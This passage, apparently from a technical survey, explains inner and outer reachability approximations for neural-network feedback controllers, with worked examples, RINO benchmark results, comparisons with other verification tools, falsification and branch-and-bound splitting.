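An example is the discrete-time plant x⁺ = x + u with the one-neuron controller u = −0.5·tanh(x) and starting states between 0.8 and 1.2. One step of the loop is the function g(x) = x − 0.5·tanh(x). Its slope is 1 − 0.5·(1 − tanh²(x)), which rises from 0.720 at x = 0.8 to 0.847 at x = 1.2. The starting interval has centre 1 and radius 0.2, and g(1) = 0.619, so the theorem gives 0.619 ± 0.144 as the inner interval and 0.619 ± 0.169 as the outer one.

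The slope of g adds the direct effect of the state, which is 1, to its effect through the controller, which lies between −0.28 and −0.15. The two effects partly cancel, and bounding x and u separately would not account for this cancellation.

After one step, every state lies in the outer interval [0.450, 0.789], where the slope of g is between 0.589 and 0.716. By the chain rule, multiplying these bounds by the slope bounds from the first step gives a slope between 0.424 and 0.607 over the two steps. The value at the centre is now g(0.619) = 0.344, and the radius is still 0.2 because the theorem applies to the original starting interval.

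| | Inner | True | Outer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one step | [0.475, 0.763] | [0.468, 0.783] | [0.450, 0.789] | 0.051 |
| After two steps | [0.259, 0.429] | [0.250, 0.456] | [0.223, 0.465] | 0.073 |

The gap between the inner and outer intervals grows even though the true range shrinks. After one step, about half of the gap comes from the inner interval falling short of the true range, and about half from the outer interval exceeding it.

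The calculation for the second step does not use the inner interval from the first, so, as Goubault and Putot point out, looseness in an inner approximation does not build up over time. A wider outer set, however, allows a wider range of slopes at the next step, so looseness in the outer approximation accumulates.

### Disturbances

The theorem also has a version for robust reachability, where a value counts only if it is attainable whatever the disturbances are. Write u for the free inputs and w for the disturbances. The outer interval is

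[a − ΣMᵤrᵤ + Σm_w r_w, b + ΣMᵤrᵤ − Σm_w r_w],

and the inner interval is

[b − Σmᵤrᵤ + ΣM_w r_w, a + Σmᵤrᵤ − ΣM_w r_w].

Free inputs widen both intervals and disturbances narrow them. In their student lecture *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, Goubault and Putot describe this as a game between two players, the free inputs and the disturbances. To be conservative, the outer interval uses the largest possible effect of the free inputs and the smallest possible effect of the disturbances, and the inner interval does the opposite.

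In the product v·y, let v be the disturbance and y the free input. The robust range is [5, 9]. Bounding the slopes over the whole box gives the outer interval [4, 12] and an inner interval containing only 8. The sharper version of the theorem needs the slope in v only where y is at its centre, where it is exactly 2. This shrinks the outer interval to [5, 11] and widens the inner one to [7, 9].

### From one function to a differential equation

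Most plants obey differential equations, and the state at time t usually has no formula. The theorem requires only an enclosure of the single trajectory from the centre of the starting box and bounds on the Jacobian with respect to the starting state. Both are outer approximations, so any outer method can supply them.

RINO uses Taylor expansions in time. An exercise in Goubault and Putot's lecture asks for bounds at time 1 on the solution of x' = −x that starts at x = 1. The exact answer is e⁻¹, or about 0.368. The Taylor method begins with a rough enclosure for the whole time step, here [0, 1]. While x is in that interval its rate of change lies between −1 and 0, so a trajectory that starts at 1 cannot leave the interval before time 1. The equation itself supplies the higher derivatives, x'' = x and x''' = −x. An expansion of order 3 gives

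x(1) = 1 − 1 + 1/2 − x(s)/6

for some time s between 0 and 1. Since x(s) lies in [0, 1], x(1) lies in [0.333, 0.5].

The starting value can now be anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. The Jacobian is a single number J that starts at 1 and obeys J' = −J. This is the same equation as for x, so J(1) also lies in [0.333, 0.5]. The theorem then gives the outer interval [0.283, 0.55]. The inner interval is empty because its lower end, 0.467, exceeds its upper end, 0.367. With an expansion of order 5, J(1) and the value of x(1) starting from 1 both lie in [0.3667, 0.375]. The inner interval becomes [0.338, 0.403] and the outer one [0.329, 0.413]. The true range is [0.331, 0.405].

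This system is linear, so its true slopes don't vary over the starting interval and the whole gap comes from the Taylor approximation. In the tanh loop, where the centre value was exact, almost all of the gap came from real variation in the slopes. The size of a gap alone does not show how much each cause contributes, but a tool can report the two terms of the formula separately.

The example also suggests that a non-empty inner interval is harder to obtain when the controller works well. A stable loop draws neighbouring trajectories together, so the slopes with respect to the starting state tend towards zero. In this system J falls to 0.0067 by time 5. With a starting radius of 0.1, the inner interval is then empty unless the enclosure of the central trajectory is narrower than 0.0013.

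### The algorithm with a network in the loop

With a neural controller, RINO proceeds as follows over one control interval:

1. It represents the states at the sampling time by affine forms and passes them through the network, using formulas such as tanh(z) = 2/(1 + e^(−2z)) − 1 for the activation functions.
2. It bounds the slopes of the network with the chain rule, using tanh' = 1 − tanh² for tanh neurons and σ' = σ(1 − σ) for sigmoid neurons, where σ is the sigmoid function. Multiplying these slopes by the Jacobian at the sampling time gives the rates at which the control changes with the starting values.
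3. It holds the control constant and expands the plant's motion in time, both for the central trajectory and for the whole set of trajectories. It does the same for the Jacobian.
4. At each time of interest it applies the theorem to every state variable, which gives an inner and an outer interval for each.
5. It carries the outer enclosures of the states, the central trajectory and the Jacobian over to the next control interval.

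The equation for the Jacobian follows from differentiating the plant's equation with respect to the starting state. If J(t) is the Jacobian at time t and the network h last read the state at time kT, then

J'(t) = (∂f/∂x)·J(t) + (∂f/∂u)·h'(x(kT))·J(kT).

The first term is the effect of the starting state through the plant's own motion, and the second is its effect through the controller. In B1, where x1' = x2 and x2' = u·x2² − x1, let s1, s2 and sᵤ be the rates at which x1, x2 and u change with one of the starting values. They obey

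s1' = s2 and s2' = −s1 + 2u·x2·s2 + x2²·sᵤ,

where sᵤ is constant within each control interval and jumps at the next sampling time.

Affine forms suit this scheme because the same noise terms are used for the network and the plant, so the control keeps its dependence on the state when it enters the plant's equation. Tools that pass the network's output to a separate program for the plant can lose this dependence.

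Rounding errors do not invalidate the result. RINO can round the enclosures of trajectories and Jacobians outwards, as outer methods usually do. It has to round inwards only in the final subtraction and addition that produce the inner interval.

The Jacobian accounts for most of the extra computation. Goubault and Putot analysed five seconds of flight for a quadrotor with 14 state variables and a conventional controller. The outer approximation alone took 6.3 seconds, and the inner and outer approximations together took 996 seconds.

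Goubault and Putot suggest monitoring the gap between the inner and outer bounds during a run and switching to smaller time steps or higher-order expansions when it grows. Smaller steps don't always help, because each step adds approximation error. For B1 with a tanh controller, they report that cutting the step from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds almost doubled the width of the outer interval for x1.

### Joint ranges and skewed boxes

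The theorem covers one state variable at a time. Its inner intervals do not combine into a joint inner set, because a starting state that leads to the wanted value of one variable may lead to the wrong value of another.

To get a joint inner set, Goubault and Putot assign each input to one output. Suppose f1 and f2 both depend on x1 and x2. For f1, they treat x1 as free and x2 as a disturbance, and for f2 they reverse the roles. The robust version of the theorem then gives an inner interval for each output, and every pair of values from the two intervals is attainable.

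The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For any target values z1 and z2 in the two intervals, each x2 has an x1 that makes f1 equal to z1, and each x1 has an x2 that makes f2 equal to z2. Replacing x1 and x2 by these matching values maps the box continuously into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this map has at least one fixed point, and at that point both outputs have their target values.

One of their examples has the outputs 5x1² + x2² − 2x1x2 − 4 and x1² + 5x2² − 2x1x2 − 4, with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. Each output depends strongly on one input, with slopes from 6.8 to 9.2, and weakly on the other, with absolute slopes up to 0.4. Each output alone has the inner interval [−0.68, 0.68]. Treating the weak input as a disturbance removes 0.4·0.1 = 0.04 from each end of this interval, so the joint inner set is the square [−0.64, 0.64]². If each output is instead assigned its weak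 input, the inner set is empty.

An upright box fails when both outputs depend strongly on both inputs. In another example, f1 = 2x1² − x1x2 − 1 and f2 = x1² + x2² − 2 on the same input box, every assignment gives an empty set. Goubault and Putot therefore change coordinates, using the inverse of the Jacobian at the centre. Here the new coordinates are

p = (2·f1 + f2)/8 and q = (3·f2 − 2·f1)/8.

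The slope of p is between 0.85 and 1.15 in x1 and at most 0.05 in x2. The slope of q is between 0.9 and 1.1 in x2 and at most 0.05 in x1. All pairs with p between −0.08 and 0.08 and q between −0.085 and 0.085 are therefore attainable. In terms of f1 and f2, these pairs form a parallelogram with sides along (3, 2) and (−1, 2), which covers about two thirds of the true joint range.

A skewed box can follow a tilted reachable set, but it still needs some thickness. In B1, where the states end up almost on a curve, RINO's skewed boxes align with the curve but are fairly precise only for the first time steps. A full-dimensional inner box also requires at least as many uncertain inputs as state variables. For example, if only one starting value is uncertain in a plant with two state variables, the reachable states at any moment form a curve.

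### Why ReLU controllers fit badly

RINO accepts only differentiable activation functions, and the theorem as stated does not cover ReLU. The theorem's proof still works if the slope near the corner may take any value from 0 to 1, but the bounds are looser.

If ReLU replaces tanh in the small loop, one step becomes x − 0.5·ReLU(x). For x between −0.2 and 0.2, the slope is 1 on the negative side and 0.5 on the positive side. The inner interval is [−0.1, 0.1], the outer interval is [−0.2, 0.2], and the true range is [−0.2, 0.1]. Shrinking the starting interval around the corner at x = 0 does not reduce the variation in slope, so the total gap between the inner and outer intervals stays at half the outer interval's width. With a smooth activation function, that fraction would shrink towards zero.

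The approximations are worse for networks with several undecided neurons. For the two-neuron network ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the slope in x1 may range from 0 to 2 and the slope in x2 from −1 to 1. Both ranges include zero, so the inner approximation contains only the value 0. The outer interval is [−3, 3]. Running the network on two inputs was enough to prove that it attains every value in [0, 2].

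Goubault and Putot considered adding an abstraction for ReLU but expected it to loosen the bounds for this kind of reason. Among the tools they compare with RINO, POLAR handles ReLU controllers but computes only outer approximations. For a ReLU controller with a linear plant in discrete time, the exact reachable sets computed with stars or hybrid zonotopes are both inner and outer approximations.

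### Other orders of "for all" and "there exists"

RINO's definition of robust reachability lets the starting state depend on the disturbance. An engineer may want a stronger guarantee, because nobody can choose a drone's starting state based on gusts that come later.

Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, extend the theorem to conditions with any sequence of "for all" and "there exists". For example, the condition can be that there is a starting state from which, whatever the disturbance, the system passes through z at some time before a deadline. The calculation starts from the value at the centre and works through the sequence from last to first. Each "there exists" widens the interval and each "for all" narrows it, by the same amounts as before. If the interval becomes empty at any step, the result is empty.

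For example, let g = x1²/4 + (x2 + 1)(x3 + 2) + (x3 + 3)², with all three inputs between −1 and 1. We want the set of values z for which there is an x1 such that for all x2 there is an x3 with g = z. At the centre, g is 11, and its absolute slopes in x1, x2 and x3 lie in [0, 0.5], [1, 3] and [4, 10]. The outer interval is 11 ± (10 − 1 + 0.5), or [1.5, 20.5], and the inner interval is 11 ± (4 − 3 + 0), or [10, 12]. The exact set is [6, 16.25].

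The bounds are much tighter when the slopes vary little. Goubault and Putot consider a vehicle that drives almost straight ahead at speed 1 for up to half a second, with a small disturbance along its path. They obtain the inner interval [−0.095, 0.590] and the outer interval [−0.100, 0.605] for the positions the vehicle can pass through no matter what the disturbance is. Mathematica's exact method gave [−0.1, 0.595] for a polynomial model of the vehicle. The exact method took about 25 seconds for this one coordinate and ran out of time on all three state variables together.

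*Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot, 2026) extends this work to the reverse problem of finding which starting states or parameters satisfy such a condition. The method divides the domain into boxes and tests each one. A test can prove that every point in the box satisfies the condition or that none does. If it proves neither, the method cuts the box in half and tests each half, down to a minimum size. The accepted boxes form an inner approximation of the solution set, and adding the undecided ones gives an outer approximation.

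The running example is to find every x such that d² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) stays within 1/4 of zero for all d between 0 and 1/4. The solutions form three separate intervals, near 1, 2 and 3. To test the box [17/18, 19/18], the method introduces a free variable z between −1/4 and 1/4 and treats x and d as disturbances. It then checks whether, for every x in the box and every d, some z makes the expression minus z equal zero. The value at the centre is 0.016. The free variable widens the inner interval by 0.25 on each side, while x narrows it by 0.130 and d by 0.063. The resulting interval, [−0.042, 0.073], contains zero, so every x in the box is a solution.

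Splitting the domain into smaller boxes is not enough, because d still ranges over its whole interval in every test. With a minimum box width of 0.001, 6.1% of the domain remained undecided. Splitting the range of d as well reduced this to 0.1% in one second.

Parameters under "there exists" need more care. For every x between −1 and 1 there is a y in the same interval with x + y = 0, but neither half of the interval contains a suitable y for every x. To prove that a box satisfies the condition, Goubault and colleagues therefore try single values for these parameters, which leaves only "for all" parameters, whose ranges can be cut without losing anything. In one problem, the task was to find all points that the hand of a moving robot arm never comes too close to. Without cutting the time interval, 93% of the area remained undecided. Cutting it reduced this to 9.2% in 5.3 seconds, and a finer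 division reduced it to 0.8% in 291 seconds.

If the solution set has no volume, as with a curve in the plane, the method's inner approximation will generally be empty no matter how fine the subdivision is. Joint inner sets have the same limitation.

None of the examples in the 2026 paper has a neural controller. But the tests require only bounds on a function's values and slopes, which RINO already computes for tanh and sigmoid loops. TORA's deadline property also has a suitable form, since it requires that for every starting state, there is a time within 5 seconds at which the state is in the goal region.

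## How wide the gap is on benchmark problems

The slope formula identifies the components of the gap but doesn't give its size for a trained controller. The main published measurements come from 2022 experiments in which Goubault and Putot used RINO to compute inner and outer intervals for every state variable of nine benchmark systems.

### The 2022 experiments

The systems have two to six state variables. In mountain car, which has continuous-time and discrete-time versions, an underpowered car has to climb a steep hill. In the cruise control benchmark, the network drives a car that follows another car. TORA is the cart with the rotating weight, and B1 to B5 are short systems of polynomial equations. All the controllers have sigmoid or tanh neurons. The networks for TORA and B1 have three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the mountain car network has two of 200.

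The starting boxes are narrow. In B1, x1 starts between 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.6. The runs last from 1 second for B4 to 7 seconds for B1, and 75 time units for mountain car. RINO used an integration step of 0.05 seconds, except for mountain car, where the step was 1. This step affects only the analysis, not how often the network reads the state, which is part of the benchmark.

The table gives the inner interval's width as a percentage of the outer interval's width at the end of each run, calculated from the published intervals. At 100%, both intervals would equal the true range.

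| Benchmark | Controller | Inner width as a share of outer width | No inner interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car, discrete | sigmoid | x1 51%, x2 50% | |
| Mountain car, continuous | sigmoid | | x1, x2 |
| TORA | tanh | x1 49%, x2 70% | x3, x4 |
| TORA | sigmoid | x1 25%, x2 66% | x3, x4 |
| Cruise control | tanh | x1 to x3 100%, x4 74% | x5, x6 |
| B1 | tanh | | x1, x2 |
| B1 | sigmoid | x1 25% | x2 |
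| B2 | sigmoid | | x1, x2 |
| B3 | tanh | x1 31% | x2 |
| B3 | sigmoid | x1 30% | x2 |
| B4 | tanh | x2 58% | x1, x3 |
| B4 | sigmoid | x2 55% | x1, x3 |
| B5 | tanh | | x1, x2, x3 |
| B5 | sigmoid | | x1, x2, x3 |

The three shares of 100% belong to the lead car in the cruise control benchmark, whose motion the network does not influence. Without these three, RINO found an inner interval for 12 of the 37 variables in these 14 runs, with a median share of about one half.

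The published tables mark a missing inner interval with either ∅ or ⊥, and Goubault and Putot define neither. The mark ∅ appears beside single variables, while one ⊥ covers the whole system in the rows for the continuous mountain car, B2 and B5. B1 with the tanh controller has two ∅ marks rather than one ⊥, although neither variable has an inner interval, so the marks may also reflect different ways the calculation failed. Neither mark implies that the true range is narrow.

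### Where the inner intervals disappear

In the cruise control benchmark, both cars obey the same equations, but the lead car brakes at a constant command of −4 while the following car receives 2u from the network. For the lead car, the inner and outer intervals agree in every printed digit. For the following car, the inner interval for position is 74% as wide as the outer one, and speed and acceleration have no inner interval at all. The plant's own equations therefore cause almost none of this gap, which appears only when the network is in the loop.

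The other benchmarks fit this pattern, though nine systems are too few to establish a rule. In every run where RINO found inner intervals for some variables but not for others, the variable whose equation contains u had none. In TORA, for example, the network sets the acceleration of the rotating weight, and RINO found inner intervals for the cart's position and speed but not for the weight's angle or its rate of turning. A likely reason is that uncertainty about the network's slopes directly enters the variables whose equations contain u, and reaches the others only after the plant has smoothed it over time.

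Mountain car is harder to explain. The discrete version has inner intervals about half as wide as the outer ones. The continuous version has no inner intervals, even though its outer interval for x1 is narrower (0.135 against 0.188). In slides from June 2022, Goubault and Putot list this loss of accuracy as still to be investigated. One possible cause is that RINO can compute the central trajectory almost exactly in discrete time but has to enclose it with Taylor expansions in continuous time. A wide enclosure alone can eliminate the inner interval.

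### Which side of the gap is loose

A share of 25% could mean that the outer interval is four times as wide as the true range, that the inner interval covers a quarter of it, or something in between. To separate the two sides, RINO also simulates sample trajectories and reports three ratios, which Goubault and Putot describe in the tool's documentation:

- γ is the inner width divided by the outer width.
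- η_o is the width of the sampled range divided by the outer width.
- η_i is the inner width divided by the width of the sampled range.

The first ratio is the product of the other two. If η_o is close to 1, the outer interval is tight and nearly all of the gap lies on the inner side. The samples always lie inside the true range (apart from rounding errors), so the outer interval is at least as tight as η_o indicates. The inner interval can be looser than η_i indicates, because the samples may miss the extremes.

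The published tables contain only the intervals, but a plot shows the samples for B1 with the sigmoid controller. The sampled values of x1 fill almost the whole outer range, and Goubault and Putot call the outer approximation very tight. At the end of the run the outer interval is [0.102, 0.153] and the inner one is [0.121, 0.134], so γ is 0.25. If the outer interval is as tight there as it looks in the plot, the inner interval covers only about a quarter of the values x1 takes.

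The plot is weaker evidence for the final time than for the run as a whole, because its vertical axis runs from above 1 down to about 0.1, and an interval 0.05 wide looks like a thin line on that scale. An outer interval one and a half times too wide would be hard to tell from an exact one. The value of η_o at the final time would resolve this.

### The refuted property in B1

In the same run, the inner range of x1 crosses the safety limit of 1, which refutes the property, so tighter outer bounds could not have proved it.

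The violation occurs well before the end of the run, by which time x1 has fallen to about 0.13. The 25% share at seven seconds therefore does not affect the refutation, which depends on the inner interval when x1 is near its limit. The interval's position matters more than its width, because it refutes the property if and only if part of it lies above 1.

### A smaller time step can widen the gap

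Goubault and Putot repeated most of the runs with an integration step of 0.01 seconds and say the precision was not notably different. That is accurate for most of the benchmarks, where the outer widths changed by less than 10%, but not for B1.

| B1 controller and variable | Outer width, step 0.05 | Outer width, step 0.01 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tanh, x1 | 0.122 | 0.238 | 2.0 times |
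| tanh, x2 | 0.051 | 0.220 | 4.3 times |
| sigmoid, x1 | 0.052 | 0.094 | 1.8 times |
| sigmoid, x2 | 0.029 | 0.070 | 2.4 times |

The smaller step also removed the one inner interval that RINO had found for B1, for x1 with the sigmoid controller.

Over seven seconds, RINO encloses the states in a new set 140 times with the larger step and 700 times with the smaller one. In B1, the smaller step makes each Taylor expansion more accurate, but the extra enclosures add more error than this removes. The smaller step also worsens the inner interval, because RINO derives it from outer bounds.

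In B3, the smaller step narrowed the outer intervals by about 6% and raised the inner share for x1 from 31% to 37% with the tanh controller and from 30% to 36% with the sigmoid controller. In TORA, it lowered the inner shares, in one case from 66% to 53%.

These runs also show how loose an outer interval can be. In B1 with the sigmoid controller, the analysis with the larger step proves that the true range of x1 is at most 0.052 wide. The smaller step gives an interval 0.094 wide, so at least 45% of that interval is values that x1 never takes at that time. Both runs use the same controller, plant and starting states, so a wide gap or a missing inner interval can result from a single setting of the analysis.

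### Why the joint inner range vanishes first

The inner intervals in the table of shares are projections. In B1, where the states end up almost on a curve, the joint inner set can be empty while x1 still has an inner interval.

A small linear example shows how this happens. Let e1 and e2 be the deviations of two starting values from their centres, each between −0.05 and 0.05, and let the final state be

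y1 = e1 + e2 and y2 = e1 + 1.02·e2.

The two outputs are almost equal, so the reachable pairs form a very thin parallelogram along the diagonal. Suppose a tool computes the values at the centre exactly and bounds every slope to within 0.02. For y1 it obtains the inner interval [−0.098, 0.098] and the outer interval [−0.102, 0.102], so the inner interval is 96% as wide as the outer one, and the same percentage holds for y2. But the slope bounds allow y2 to have the same slopes as y1, in which case the outputs would be equal and all reachable pairs would lie on a line, which has no area. The tool cannot exclude this case, so it cannot guarantee any joint inner set with positive area.

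An error of 0.02 in the slopes is small compared with the parallelogram's length but as large as the difference that determines its thickness. A controller that draws trajectories towards a common path produces long, thin sets like this one. The empty joint set does not matter for a property of x1 alone, such as the limit of 1 in B1.

### RINO, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*

Goubault and Putot also compared RINO's outer intervals and running times with those of two other tools, neither of which computes inner bounds. Verisig 2.0 propagates Taylor models, each a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. ReachNN* approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function. Both tools use a separate program, Flow*, to handle the plant.

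RINO was 13 to 638.5 times faster than the other two tools, even though its times include the inner approximation. For these comparisons, RINO ran outside the software container in which the other tools ran. With all three tools inside the container, RINO was 8.9 to 500.8 times faster. RINO used a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, while the other tools used much smaller steps taken from an earlier published package. With a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, Verisig 2.0 completed only the TORA benchmark.

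Neither RINO nor Verisig 2.0 always gives narrower intervals. Outside TORA, the two tools can be compared on 28 variables, and their interval widths differ by about 10% or less on 21 of them. On the other seven, Verisig 2.0's intervals are between 0.6 and 2.9 times as wide as RINO's. Even within B2, Verisig 2.0's interval is 2.6 times as wide for x1 but 40% narrower for x2. ReachNN*'s intervals are usually wider than RINO's, often by a factor of 2 to 10, but they are 3% narrower for x1 in B1 with the tanh controller. ReachNN* ran out of memory on TORA and timed out on cruise control.

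The TORA widths are not comparable. With the tanh controller, RINO's outer interval for x4 is [0.307, 0.332] and Verisig 2.0's is [0.492, 0.524], which do not overlap. Valid outer intervals for the same loop at the same time must overlap, because both contain the true range. Either the tools analysed different loops or times, or at least one result is wrong.

### Measurements since 2022

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, tested RINO against six other tools, including their own. They report verdicts, running times and plots of outer sets, but no inner widths, and the plots omit RINO's sets. Of the 17 tasks with smooth controllers in their suite, RINO verified ten, disproved two, left one unresolved and crashed on four. They attribute the crashes to division by zero.

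Their times partly confirm the earlier ones. Where RINO finished, it was about 5 to 196 times faster than Verisig 2.0. In 2022, Goubault and Putot had also concluded from published timings that RINO was much faster than POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, but the direct comparison does not support this. For smooth controllers, the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR. It took 1.1 seconds on B1 with the sigmoid controller, while RINO took 1.0. On an attitude control task with six state variables, it took 10.6 seconds, while RINO took 121.3.

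An inner interval could have helped with the unresolved task, B5 with a sigmoid controller. The goal requires x1 to lie between −0.43 and −0.15 after ten control steps. RINO's outer interval from 2022, [−0.461, −0.419], extends past the lower limit. An inner interval containing any value below −0.43 would have proved that some trajectories miss the goal at that step, but B5 is one of the systems for which RINO found none. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 both disproved the property. Both of RINO's disproofs were on B4, where the outer interval for x1 lies entirely outside the goal, so no inner bound is necessary.

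Other work measures looseness without a guaranteed inner set. For a network that models a water tank, *RampoNN* (2025) compares the volumes of outer sets with the range of about ten million random samples, which it treats as the ground truth. Because samples can miss extreme states, this method tends to overstate how loose the outer sets are. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) starts with exact reachable sets, represented as hybrid zonotopes, for controllers that keep a memory of earlier inputs. To limit the computation, it replaces the exact graph of some ReLU neurons with a triangle, choosing neurons that should have little effect on the result. When the exact set can still be computed, comparing it with the relaxed set measures the looseness of the outer bound directly.

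Akinwande and colleagues also computed certified inner sets for neural feedback systems in 2026, but worked backwards from a target. These sets contain starting states from which every trajectory reaches the target, so their widths are not comparable with RINO's.

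## Narrowing the gap with checked trajectories and splitting

A single trajectory that enters the unsafe set is enough to refute a safety property. This does not require an inner approximation of the whole reachable set, and RINO often failed to find one on the 2022 benchmarks. The tools in the yearly competition therefore search for violations with simulations. If they find none, they try to prove safety with outer bounds, often splitting the set of starting states to tighten those bounds.

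### Checking a suspicious run

A simulator solves the plant's equation in small time steps and makes a small error at each one. The simplest scheme, forward Euler, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a step. For x' = −x with x(0) = 1, two steps of half a second give x(1) = 0.25, while the exact value is about 0.368. If values below 0.3 are unsafe, the simulation shows a violation that does not occur. For x' = x with the same initial value, the same two steps give 2.25 instead of about 2.718, so the simulation misses a violation if the upper limit is 2.5. Practical simulators are far more accurate, but they usually give no guaranteed bound on their error, so a simulated violation does not prove that the exact trajectory is unsafe.

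A validated simulation starts from a single state or a tiny box and computes an outer approximation that is guaranteed to contain the trajectory. If this enclosure lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some time, the trajectory is also in the unsafe set at that time, which refutes the safety property. A partial overlap does not refute the property, because the trajectory may be in the part of the enclosure outside the unsafe set.

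For x' = −x, the Taylor expansion of order 5 gave the enclosure [0.3667, 0.375] for x(1). This proves a violation if values below 0.4 are unsafe. If only values below 0.37 are unsafe, the violation is still real, but the enclosure doesn't prove it because it extends above 0.37. An expansion of order 7 narrows the enclosure to [0.3678, 0.3681], which proves the violation.

This method also works for unsafe sets that restrict several variables at once, unlike separate inner intervals. The enclosure of one trajectory is a small set in the full state space, so a tool can check directly whether it lies inside the unsafe set.

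Sasaki and colleagues describe how CORA automates the procedure for most benchmarks. It first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run as a reachability analysis. Otherwise, it tries to verify the specification for all starting states. JuliaReach picks a starting state and encloses its trajectory. In the airplane benchmark, the sideways position and three angles must stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds. JuliaReach starts every variable at its highest value, and the enclosure leaves the safe range within seven control periods. The computation takes 1.9 seconds.

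CROWN-Reach also searches for violations by sampling, but its entry in the competition report does not mention a rigorous check afterwards. This matters little for the 2026 results, because CORA refuted the same seven instances.

In the competition's separate falsification category, eight tools looked for inputs that make a simulated model violate a requirement (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Such tools typically score each run by how close it comes to a violation and use the scores to guide the search. One of them, ARIsTEO, is designed for models that take hours to simulate, so it searches on a faster approximate model and then checks each violation on the original. The organisers also re-check the submitted runs. Re-checking confirms that the executable model violates the requirement, which is a weaker result than a guaranteed enclosure of the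 differential equation's solution.

### Inner intervals from two runs

Two checked runs can also give an inner interval for a single state variable. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) prove in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that the state at a fixed time depends continuously on the starting state if the plant's equation and the network are Lipschitz continuous. Networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons are Lipschitz continuous. If the set of starting states is also connected, the variable takes every value between its values at that time in the two runs, by the same intermediate value argument as for network outputs.

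The errors in the two runs shrink the interval slightly. If one run ends with x1 in [0.20, 0.21] and the other with x1 in [0.34, 0.36], then x1 certainly takes every value in [0.21, 0.34]. If the two enclosures overlap, the runs give no inner interval.

Two runs can give a better estimate of the range than slope bounds. In the small tanh loop, where x becomes x − 0.5·tanh(x) at each step, runs from 0.8 and 1.2 end at 0.250 and 0.456 after two steps. The interval between them is the true range, while the mean-value theorem gave only [0.259, 0.429]. The method also works with ReLU controllers. For x − 0.5·ReLU(x) with x between −0.2 and 0.2, runs from the two ends give −0.2 and 0.1, again the true range, while slope bounds give [−0.1, 0.1].

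Both examples are easy because the final state increases with the starting state, so its extreme values occur at the ends of the starting interval. With several starting variables and a nonlinear loop, the extremes can occur anywhere in the starting set, and a tool has to search for them. A loop that draws trajectories together causes the same difficulty as before, because the two end values may differ by less than the errors in their enclosures.

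### Controllers that switch between commands

The argument fails for a controller that chooses from a list of commands. Suppose x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, then becomes x + 1 if it is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise. Runs from the two ends finish at −1.1 and 1.1, but no run finishes between −1 and 1.

In VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance benchmark in the competition, the system issues one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not climb" or "descend". It has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The network for the previous advisory scores every possible new one, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the state, but the advisory changes abruptly. A state is unsafe if the aircraft is within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude.

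Suppose one run passes 150 feet above the intruder and another passes 150 feet below it at the same moment. If the controller were continuous, some starting state would lead to the intruder's exact altitude at that moment, which would prove a violation, but with discrete advisories every run may pass safely above or below.

CROWN-Reach bounds the scores at each step and checks whether the same advisory has the highest score for every state in the current set. As long as it does, all trajectories receive the same command, so the jump does not matter. If states in the set have different advisories, an analysis has to follow each advisory separately.

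### Splitting the initial set

If simulations find no violation and the outer set still overlaps the unsafe set, a tool can split the set of starting states into pieces and analyse each one. The union of the pieces' outer sets is an outer approximation for the whole set, and it is usually tighter than the original because smaller boxes give tighter bounds on the network and less dependency loss. Runs from the pieces also add attained values, which can widen the inner interval.

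The product x(10 − x), with x between 3 and 5, can stand in for a loop with one starting variable. Its true range is [21, 25], and interval arithmetic gives the following outer intervals.

| Pieces | Outer interval | Excess over the true width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [15, 35] | 16 |
| 2 | [18, 30] | 8 |
| 4 | [19.5, 27.5] | 4 |

The values at the two ends are 21 and 25, so two evaluations already give an inner interval equal to the true range. The excess in the table is therefore also the gap between the inner and outer intervals.

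Suppose values above 27 are unsafe. With four pieces, only the last one, from 4.5 to 5, has an outer interval that exceeds 27. Cutting this piece in half gives upper bounds of 26.125 and 26.25, which completes the proof of safety. This procedure, called branch and bound, verifies a piece, refutes it or splits it again. A proof requires verifying every piece, while a single refuted piece is enough to refute the property for the whole set. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to nonlinear plants in discrete time.

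The procedure may never finish. Suppose values above 25 are unsafe. The system is safe, but any piece of width w that ends at x = 5 has the upper bound 25 + 5w, which is above 25 for every w, so the last piece always needs another split. Tools therefore stop at a minimum width or a time limit and leave the property unresolved.

Everett, Habibi and How measured the effect of splitting on a linear plant with two state variables in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021). Their error measure compares the area of the outer set with the area of the smallest axis-aligned box around sampled states, and is zero when the two are equal. Their method, Reach-LP, uses linear programs, while the earlier Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programs.

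| Method | Error, whole set | Time | Error, 16 pieces | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach-LP | 848 | 0.63 s | 19.87 | 9.87 s |
| Reach-SDP | 206 | 20.31 s | 19.35 | 347.14 s |

Splitting reduced Reach-LP's error by a factor of 43 but took about 16 times the computation. After splitting, Reach-LP and Reach-SDP were almost equally tight, although Reach-SDP took 35 times as long. In this test, Reach-LP needed splitting to verify that the state would avoid an unsafe region and end in a goal square after five steps.

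Even with 16 pieces, the outer set had about 21 times the area of the sampled box. Samples can miss extreme states, so some of the extra area may be reachable.

### Choosing which piece to split

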